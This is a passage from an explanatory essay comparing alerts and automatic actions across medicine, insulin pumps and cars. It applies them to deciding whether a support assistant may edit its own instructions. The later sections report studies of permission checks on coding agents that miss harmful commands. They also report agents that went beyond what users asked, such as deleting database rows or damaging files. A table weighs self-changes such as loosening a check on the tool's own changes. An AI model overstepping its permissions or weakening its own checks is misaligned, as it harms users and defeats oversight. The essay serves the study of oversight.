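The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought clinicians had probably got distracted before they called the pharmacist. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed. David Bates, a patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial about the trial, was still concerned, because the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections. He judged that going without it was riskier for those patients than the combination would have been.

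Whether one delay per 21 avoided combinations is acceptable depends on how much bleeding the block prevented. If, for illustration, one in 50 patients who take both drugs had a serious bleed, avoiding 85 combinations would prevent fewer than two bleeds and cause four delays. If the risk were one in five, the block would prevent 17 bleeds, and the four delays would be much easier to justify. Strom called this one of the very few interactions that researchers had shown to matter, so the case for blocking would be even weaker for most other drug warnings.

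Penn Medicine reports that the hospital's ethics board had first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. The same board stopped the trial about six months in. The hospitals then abandoned the block, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). Strom recommended keeping hard stops for cases with no acceptable exception, such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

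Few edits to an assistant's instructions are as clear-cut as that. A hard stop triggered by the outdated refund line would also block an urgent correction to the fraud-reporting phone number. An exception process helps only if people complete it. The Philadelphia delays probably happened because nobody made the calls, so it would make sense to send a second person a list of edits still blocked after an hour.

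### Alerts that may have done harm

One large trial found signs that even a message people can close might have harmed patients, though how it could do so is less obvious than with the near hard stop. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms at first, and hospital staff often miss it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition at six US hospitals to usual care or a pop-up that alerted clinicians to the injury and linked to a set of low-risk tests.

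Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had their injury get worse, needed dialysis or died. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

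Chance could also explain the deaths at the smaller hospitals. The researchers planned to compare hospitals and added a test for differences between them before alerts began at those two, but they decided to group the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided in many ways, and some will show a worrying difference by luck, so the p-value of 0.003 is weaker evidence than it looks. Adjusting for differences between patients also reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58.

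However, two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at the two hospitals died, the same share as in the usual-care group. So the gap was not due to unusually good luck in the usual-care group, although the alert group may still have been unlucky. An earlier trial by Wilson's group at a different hospital also found slightly more deaths with an alert (7.7% against 7.1%), but that difference was too small to count as evidence.

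If the alert did cause deaths, nobody has found out how. Accounting for intravenous fluids did not explain the deaths, although fluids can overload a patient whose kidneys are failing and clinicians ordered them somewhat more often with the alert (38.4% against 34.8%). Drugs, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths either. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or pushed them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may have had other safeguards that caught such mistakes. Wilson writes in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021) that the team reviewed every death at the two hospitals and found no common cause.

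A later trial partly tests the fluid explanation. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,208 patients at a hospital in Nanjing. The system sent clinicians phone messages with general advice, at most three per patient. Clinicians' behaviour changed much more than in the US trial. The share of patients who got new intravenous fluids within two days rose from 61.8% to 82.6%, and the share who had a urine test almost tripled. Yet kidney function was no better. Deaths in hospital were somewhat higher (19.9% against 17.7%), as was dialysis (18.8% against 15.9%), but both differences could easily be due to chance. If extra fluid had caused the US deaths, a much larger increase in fluids should probably have produced a clearer rise in deaths here. The comparison is less secure because the researchers excluded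 more than half of the patients after randomization, mostly because the software could not screen them precisely.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. The risk of death was about the same with and without alerts (relative risk 0.96, confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, at about 68 patients per 1,000 instead of 59, but the researchers rated the certainty of that finding as very low. The increase could reflect overtreatment, or kidney specialists getting involved sooner. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse when the alert came with treatment advice, although that result relied heavily on non-randomized studies.

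This makes it unlikely that kidney alerts generally increase deaths, but an average over many hospitals can hide harm at a few. Even with only the US trial, I would still think chance probably accounts for much of the difference, since a pop-up that barely changed measured care is unlikely to have nearly doubled deaths. But the alert had no proven benefit to justify even a small risk, and Wilson and colleagues advised hospitals not to introduce such alerts.

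The trial's safety checks could not have caught the problem in time. Its interim analysis took place before the two smaller hospitals joined, and the checks did not separate results by hospital. A company could make the same mistake by tracking only the assistant's average performance. For example, a new line about refunds could help most customers while misleading everyone who bought through a reseller.

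### What to log

To weigh the interruptions its alerts cause against their benefits, a company needs to record every alert shown, including repeats and copies sent to different people, and count only the accepted changes that last. Suppose the assistant shows 600 pop-ups in a year and the owner makes 30 lasting changes, or one for every 20 pop-ups. Some of those changes would have happened anyway. The company can estimate how many by randomly withholding some alerts while still logging them, as the kidney trial did for its usual-care group. If the owner would have made 24 of the 30 changes without being interrupted, the pop-ups led to six extra changes, or one for every 100 pop-ups.

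Delays need to be recorded separately, because a blocked or postponed edit can look like a success. The useful measure is the time from when somebody first needed a change to when it took effect, including abandoned edits. An average is not enough, because in the Philadelphia trial four long delays mattered more than the 190 other blocks.

For each accepted change, the log should also record whether anyone reversed it, whether complaints or wrong answers increased, and which customers were affected. Teams tend to investigate the recommendations that people reject, but reviewers found the eight bad alerts that doctors in Seoul had followed only because they also checked the alerts that seemed to have worked.

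## Deciding whether acting beats warning

If the owner of the support assistant ignores most of its drafts, the company could let the assistant publish them itself. Trials of hospital alerts provide little evidence on whether that would help, because in almost all of them a clinician still had to place the order. Better evidence comes from insulin pumps and cars, which exist in two versions that detect the same problem. One version only sounds an alarm, while the other also acts on the problem. Some hospital orders also go ahead unless a clinician removes them, and these are the closest match to a veto window.

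### Pumps that stop delivering insulin

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a pump that delivers insulin all day at a programmed background rate. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, hypoglycaemia that lasts two to four hours may lead to seizures, and the body defends itself less well at night. A pump linked to a glucose sensor can sound an alarm, but the wearer may be unconscious by then. Manufacturers therefore made the pump stop delivering insulin for up to two hours if the wearer doesn't acknowledge the alarm, then go back to the programmed rate.

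On the ladder of authority, suspending insulin automatically is a warning with a short veto window, followed by an action that expires. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of pumps that do this, with 1,130 participants in total. Ten of the studies were randomized. The benefit is fairly clear. *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports that suspension reduced the time people spent with low glucose more than a pump and sensor alone did. It also reduced moderate and severe episodes, especially in people who don't feel the symptoms.

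The drawback was too little insulin at other times. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* concludes that suspension slightly increased high glucose. The more serious worry was ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in people who go too long without insulin, but it was infrequent. The trials are better evidence for the benefit than for the rarity of ketoacidosis. The largest had 247 participants and some lasted only two weeks, so they could easily have missed a rare harm. Device makers also funded five of the 11 studies and gave in-kind support to three more.

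Newer pumps act before glucose gets low. One system, Basal-IQ, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and suspends insulin if it expects a reading of 80 mg/dL or less, or if the current reading is already 70 or less. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* rates prediction as more effective than waiting for the low. A system that acts on predictions will also sometimes pause insulin when no low was coming, so the harm from an unnecessary pause matters more, though it seems to be small. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 predictive pauses in ten people who needed no sugar during them. The pauses lasted 41 minutes on average, and glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL after the ones long enough to measure. Because these were the pauses that went well, they show the usual effect of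 a pause rather than the worst case.

Automatic suspension also created a new kind of mistake. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement by Italian specialists, warns of "double treatment", in which the wearer eats sugar to correct a low while the pump is still withholding insulin. Each correction is reasonable, but together they push glucose too high. The same could happen with the support assistant. If customers complain about long answers, the owner might lower the length limit in the settings on the same day the assistant adds "be brief" to its own instructions.

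The position statement also says that if the pump keeps suspending delivery at the same time of day, the insulin settings need to change. The suspend function only pauses delivery and then returns to the old rate, so the wearer or a doctor has to work out why the lows keep coming. Even in the best-tested case of a machine that acts, the machine makes a temporary change and leaves the lasting one to a person. A tool that rewrites its own instructions makes the lasting change itself.

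### Cars that brake

Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes. The evidence on these systems is extensive but observational, because nobody has assigned them to drivers at random. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues matched equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police reports from 13 US states. Cars with only the warning hit the vehicle ahead 16% less often than cars with neither system, and cars with both did so 49% less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%.

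The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled. As a stand-in for time in traffic, they counted how often other vehicles hit it from behind, which its own collision system should not affect:

*crash reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it)*

An earlier study, *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), casts some doubt on that assumption. It compared crash rates per insured vehicle in 22 states and included a low-speed system that braked without warning at speeds up to 19 mph.

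| Change compared with no system | Warning alone | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Getting hit from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |
| Rear-end crashes of both kinds, where cars with no system have 200 | 160 | 145 | 170 |

The last row is a rough calculation that assumes a car with no system hits others as often as others hit it. This is true of the average car because every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that is hit. By this count, cars that warned and braked had slightly more rear-end crashes than cars that only warned. They prevented far more of the crashes they would have caused, but other drivers ran into them more often, probably because a car that brakes hard by itself gives the driver behind less time to react.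 Braking may still have been the better design, since it prevented many more injury crashes in which the equipped car hit another.

The comparison is imperfect because the cars with warnings and the cars with braking came partly from different makers, and for the low-speed system Cicchino had to compare against other luxury models. Drivers who pay extra for a warning system may also be more careful, or drive in lighter traffic, which would explain why fewer people hit them from behind. Dividing Cicchino's figure for hitting others by the figure for getting hit (0.73 ÷ 0.87) adjusts for this and lowers the benefit of warning alone to 16%, the same as in Aukema's study.

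Getting hit from behind seems to have become less of a problem for newer cars with automatic braking, although the evidence is indirect. *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a page from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that the estimated benefit of automatic braking was 50% when based on actual mileage and 48% with the crash-based method. If cars with automatic braking still got hit from behind 20% more often, the crash-based method should have given about 58%.

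PARTS, the partnership that page describes, pools data from carmakers and the regulator and also produced Aukema's study. Its newest large study of injuries, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), covers 98 million vehicles. Automatic braking reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%, those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and fatal or serious ones by 41.8%. The study has no separate figure for warnings because few newer models have a warning without braking. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) gives the same reason and reports that the benefit of braking rose from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest. The evidence that braking works better than warning therefore still comes from older cars.

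Steering shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the injury study by PARTS, warning drivers that they were leaving their lane made no significant difference to the number of cars that ran off the road. Cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer of these crashes. Aukema and colleagues suggest that the benefit is small partly because drivers may switch lane systems off about half the time. An owner can also switch off an assistant's automatic edits, so a company that counts only the edits made while the feature was on will overestimate its benefit.

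### Truck drivers and false braking

Large trucks are an exception. *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), from IIHS, an institute funded by US car insurers, compared trucks from 62 carriers over more than two billion miles. Warning alone cut rear-end crashes by 44%, and automatic braking cut them by 41%. Trucks with a warning also had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds, and those with braking had 12% fewer. The study covered only about 2,000 crashes, so the small differences may be chance, but braking showed no sign of the large advantage it has in cars.

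IIHS had not expected this, and suggests that the cause may be who drives trucks and how, or the particular systems that each carrier bought. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably. If so, automatic action would add little. It may also add little for an assistant whose owner already reads and publishes most of its good drafts.

Acting on a false alarm can also create a danger that a warning would not. If a car's system mistakes a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle, a warning startles the driver, but automatic braking slows the car in moving traffic. When NHTSA stepped up an investigation in 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints about unexpected braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Counting reports from all sources, the fault may have contributed to 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries, though these are allegations.

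Figures like these depend heavily on who collects them. When NHTSA (2026) closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas, it had found about 25,900 reports of unexpected braking, one for every 27 cars, and no recorded crashes or injuries. Almost all the reports came from the manufacturer, while owners had sent the regulator only 1,182 complaints, one for every 590 cars. A company that waits for customers to complain about an assistant's bad edits could undercount them by as much.

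Complaints may also go unresolved. In a later Honda investigation, NHTSA (2025) reviewed 475 reports from about 295,000 vehicles. Honda said some customers may not have understood the system well enough. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. An automatic edit to an assistant's instructions can cause similar disputes, because the wrong answers may appear only with certain questions. If the log keeps the exact instructions in force during each conversation, the company can settle the dispute by rerunning the conversation with those instructions.

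The regulator is still working out how much false braking is acceptable. On 24 November 2026, it proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet a standard that requires both warning and braking. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems do not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. The delay concerns those harder conditions, in which the systems have yet to prove reliable, rather than automatic braking in general, which almost every new car already has.

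### Orders that go ahead by default

A collision system has seconds to act, and a pump may have an hour or two. The owner of the support assistant usually has days but doesn't get round to the draft. Hospital order sets are a better comparison for that kind of inaction. An order set is a form that lists the usual tests and drugs for a situation, and its designer decides which boxes are already ticked.

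Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed 18 hospital studies of software changes that influenced clinicians without interrupting them. Nine of the changes altered a default, and all nine moved care in the intended direction. Some of the effects were very large:

| Change to the default | Share with the order before | Share with the order after |
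|---|---|---|
| Platelet count after a platelet transfusion: box ticked in advance | 7.0% | 59.4% |
| Red-cell measurement after a red-cell transfusion: box ticked in advance | 8.3% | 57.5% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash: added automatically to admission orders | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Continuous heart monitoring: removed from the default orders | 79.1% | 21.3% |

By comparison, the pop-up that Blecker and colleagues tested raised prescribing of a heart-failure drug by about five percentage points. The hospital that had ticked the platelet box later unticked it, and orders fell back to 7.5%. It is hard to think of another cause that would have started and stopped at the same time. The evidence on defaults is otherwise weaker than the evidence on pumps, because none of these default changes was tested in a randomized trial and the reviewers rated none of the default studies as having a low risk of bias.

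A bad default also changes behavior as effectively as a good one. The share of patients who got a platelet count rose by 52 percentage points, but that increase doesn't show how many of the extra patients needed the test. About 40% of patients still did not get one after the change, so clinicians did not always accept the tick. Checking whether they removed it for the right patients would require reading the records, as the reviewers in Seoul did for drug alerts.

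One study in the review shows that a default can have side effects. A hospital set the number of opioid tablets on discharge prescriptions to 10 or 20, having had no preset number before. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets per prescription did not change. The share for 20 tablets fell by only about 7 points, so roughly 16 points of the 23-point rise must have come from other quantities. Some doctors who would have prescribed fewer than 10 may have accepted the default. Raban and colleagues counted the result as an improvement, which it was by the share of 10-tablet prescriptions, but the hospital wanted patients to go home with fewer tablets.

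These forms are only a partial model for a veto window, because a ticked box has no effect until a clinician signs the order. The box is a recommendation with the answer already filled in. The assistant could do the equivalent by inserting the new refund line when the owner opens the instruction file to edit something else. The line would go live with the owner's edit unless the owner removed it. Judging by the table above, this could work very well, and the owner would at least have the line in front of them.

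A veto window removes that protection, since the change takes effect even if nobody opens the file. In the closest match in the review, a hospital set antibiotic orders to stop automatically after 48 hours, and use of injected antibiotics fell by 25%. The new risk is that a patient who still needs the drug loses it because nobody was paying attention, much as the near hard stop in Philadelphia delayed treatment for four patients. The fall in total use doesn't measure how often that happens. Likewise, a company that adopts a veto window should not treat a lack of cancellations as approval without checking whether anybody read the notices.

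### Conditions that favour acting

A simple calculation explains why acting helped so much in cars and so little in trucks. Suppose that a share *q* of a system's signals are right. A person would act in time on a share *r* of the right ones and a share *w* of the wrong ones. If a correct action brings a benefit *B* and a wrong one does harm *H*, then acting beats warning when:

*q × (1 − r) × B > (1 − q) × (1 − w) × H*

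The left side is the value of the good actions the person would have missed, and the right side is the harm from the bad ones the person would have stopped. If 90% of the assistant's drafts are good and its owner publishes 30% of them, good and bad alike, automatic publishing is better as long as a bad line does less than nine times as much harm as a good line does good. If a more attentive owner publishes 90% of the good drafts and still only 30% of the bad ones, the limit drops to about 1.3 times. The calculation leaves out the burden of interruptions and the chance that people watch less closely once a system acts for them. It also assumes the system goes on detecting problems as well as before.

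The cases in which acting did well have several things in common, and each of them affects one of the terms in that inequality.

One is that the action is narrow. The pump can stop insulin and the collision system can slow the car, but neither can respond in a way it wasn't designed to. A narrow action can be tested thoroughly because it can go wrong in only so many ways. In Cicchino's data, the system with the fewest total rear-end crashes was also the narrowest, since it worked only at low speed.

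The signal is also fast, and people have good reason to trust it. The same action achieves less when detection is harder. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that systems reduced rear-end crashes by 53% with other cars, but by 41% with motorcycles and 38% with medium or heavy trucks. Aukema and colleagues found a reduction of 50% on straight roads and 34% on curves. The newest injury study found a reduction of 8.5% for pedestrians and cyclists. A company should therefore be cautious about letting an assistant make one kind of change on its own because it has a good record with another.

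Designers have limited the worst case too. The older pumps pause insulin for at most two hours, so one false reading cannot stop it all night, although a faulty sensor could trigger further pauses. The worst case is less limited for automatic braking, because even a brief false activation can cause a crash on a busy road. Braking succeeds anyway because real emergencies are common and serious enough to outweigh the false activations.

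Finally, the action is easy to reverse. The pump resumes by itself and a clinician can untick a box. A driver can speed up again after a false activation, unless another vehicle has already hit the car.

The self-changes below are judged by the same four conditions.

| Self-change | Narrow action | Fast, trusted signal | Bounded worst case | Easy reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a backup model during an outage | Yes | Yes: the main model answers or it doesn't | Yes, if the switch expires | Yes |
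| Pausing answers on one topic and passing the questions to staff | Yes | Depends on what triggers the pause | Mostly: customers wait longer | Yes |
| Storing a note that later conversations will load | Looks narrow, but can affect any answer | No | No | Partly: later notes may build on it |
| Rewriting the refund line | Yes | Partly: the policy page can confirm it | No: every customer who asks gets the new line | The text, but not the emails already sent |
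| Rewriting the code that issues refunds | Rarely | Partly: tests cover known cases | Only with a spending limit | The code, but not the payments |
| Retraining the model | No | No | No | Only with a saved copy |
| Loosening a check on the tool's own changes | No: it affects every later change | No | No | The rule, but not what got through |

Only the outage switch clearly meets all four, and pausing a topic comes close. Both are temporary, like the pump's suspension, and leave the assistant's instructions unchanged. The changes that would improve the assistant do worse, mainly because it takes a long time to find out whether they were right. A car's sensors can show within seconds whether there was an obstacle, but a misleading sentence about refunds may go unnoticed until a customer disputes a charge weeks later. By then the assistant may have made several other changes based on the same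 misunderstanding.

The assistant also has less need to act quickly than a device that pauses insulin, whose user may be unconscious and unable to approve the pause. The company can nearly always ask someone before changing a line about refunds. A day's delay means another day of wrong answers, but the company can estimate that harm from the number of refund questions it gets.

The pause could limit that cost without letting the assistant rewrite anything. When the policy page contradicts its instructions, the assistant could stop answering refund questions, send them to staff and tell the owner why. A pump can safely return to its programmed rate after two hours because most lows pass, but an outdated refund line will still be wrong tomorrow. If the owner hasn't replied when the pause runs out, the question should go to a second person before the assistant starts promising 30 days again.

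## Checking whether reviewers catch bad changes

The safety of an advisory-only design depends on how reliably the reviewer catches bad recommendations. If the support assistant drafts a refund line that misstates the policy and the owner approves it without noticing the error, customers get the same wrong answer as if the assistant had published the line itself.

A company can't tell from its approval rate whether its reviewers stop bad changes. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 changes, three of them harmful, and a reviewer rejects three. The approval rate is 97% whether the reviewer rejected the three harmful changes or three good ones. To measure what share of harmful changes reviewers catch, somebody has to know which changes are harmful, and the easiest way is to plant some harmful ones among the proposals.

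### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large study of whether people catch dangerous commands. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask the developer to approve them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that an automatic check decides instead. Before the change, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and the dangerous command never ran.

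Testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the check did equally well throughout the session.

It might seem sensible to use both. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

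| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding the people would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers' low catch rate only partly explains this. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught 6. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people too. A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first, but the testers had little chance of doing so because they had no information about the project that the check lacked. The owner of the support assistant, by contrast, may know things that no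 test on past tickets would reveal, such as a company plan to change the refund period again next month.

An owner might also do better because the testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing to lose from a mistake. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong sentence about refunds can look reasonable. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than it looks, since Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment for the planted command at random. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The study's results also favour a product Anthropic sells. None of the commands was a change to the tool itself.

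### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they are willing to disagree with it when the question seems worth their time.

Many users also turn off the prompts, so a study of people answering prompts leaves them out. By June 2026, 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the tool to stop asking about a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in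 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious unrequested harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

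That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result also depends on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. For example, if they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, known serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and the advantage would disappear.

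The check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harm nobody noticed. The same version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. People reject only 3% of all prompts in ordinary use, so they can't be blocking many more good actions than the check does, and the check's main advantage over them is in catching harm.

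The size of that advantage depends on the cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear, and the check missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded that permission. We therefore can't assume that its 89% catch rate on clearly dangerous commands would hold for edits to an assistant's instructions, where the harm is usually less obvious. Anthropic itself warns that switching to the check may be a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

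Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't keep them safe. But he notes that the check would still have let through 11% of the planted commands, and he wants independent verification of the company's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. That seems fair. The experiment is good evidence that approving a long stream of commands is a poor safeguard, but only moderate evidence that this check is a good one.

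### Automation bias among experts

The testers may have failed because the work bored them. Doctors diagnosing a patient have more reason to pay attention, but automation bias affects them too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors given error-free suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

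That average understates the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the other three cases contained no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, their scores on the flawed cases must have differed by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, so some never saw the errors.

Experienced reviewers catch more bad suggestions than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When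 it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so the size of the drop may not carry over to practice. The opening run of correct suggestions is realistic, though, because an assistant whose first ten drafts were good gives its owner the same reason to trust it.

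Experts did better in other studies. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions took away much of that benefit, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that people resist a wrong suggestion when they could have worked out the right answer alone. If so, an owner who knows the refund policy well is more likely to catch a bad change than one who inherited the assistant from a colleague.

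A person and a machine together can also do worse than the machine alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 50 physicians that compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

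These results don't justify removing reviewers. The doctors in the trial were free to ignore the model, so they were not acting as a final check on its answers. An average over many tasks also hides the tasks where the person has knowledge the machine lacks. But a company can't assume that adding a human reviewer to an automatic check will improve the outcome. It has to test whether the reviewer catches anything the check misses, as in the table of planted commands.

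### Defects that pass the visible tests

Approving a command takes seconds, but the assistant's owner may have a whole afternoon to consider a draft. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to reviewing a draft. They asked 36 programmers to each build six short functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests did not catch. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions, and the programmers could read the code, try their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

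Programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An owner's confidence in a draft is therefore very little evidence that the draft is fine. Time spent was a better sign of whether programmers had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

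Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. These percentages are rough because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a single catch rate can obscure large differences between reviewers and between defects.

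Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, programmers fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the pattern is real, the extra caution after a failure wears off quickly.

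Seeing their own results may have helped the programmers for longer. After the first three tasks, they learned how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Practice could explain some or all of that rise, since there was no comparison group that didn't get results. It would still take a company little effort to tell reviewers which of the changes they approved later went wrong, which most reviewers never hear.

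### Losing the skill to review

If reviewers catch bad changes because they are skilled in the subject, a tool that does the work for them may slowly make them worse at reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills it requires, and that people are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where their oversight matters most. In an interview with Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular AI user said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything.

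Automation can cause two separate problems. People can gradually lose skills they don't practise, and they can fail to take over when the automation breaks down. Even someone whose skills are intact can fail to take over if they haven't been following events. The simulated control task mentioned at the start is evidence of the second problem, but it was too short to show the first.

With the support assistant, the gradual loss could weaken the review. After a year of approving drafts, the owner may forget why the instructions distinguish between annual and monthly subscribers, and so may not notice when a tidier draft drops the distinction. The owner could keep in practice by occasionally writing a change without help and comparing it with the assistant's draft. This is a reasonable precaution, but the studies described here did not test it.

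An advisory-only design preserves the reviewer's skill only if the reviewer does some of the thinking. An owner who approves every draft without reading it loses practice just as fast as one whose assistant publishes automatically.

### Fewer, larger and better-explained decisions

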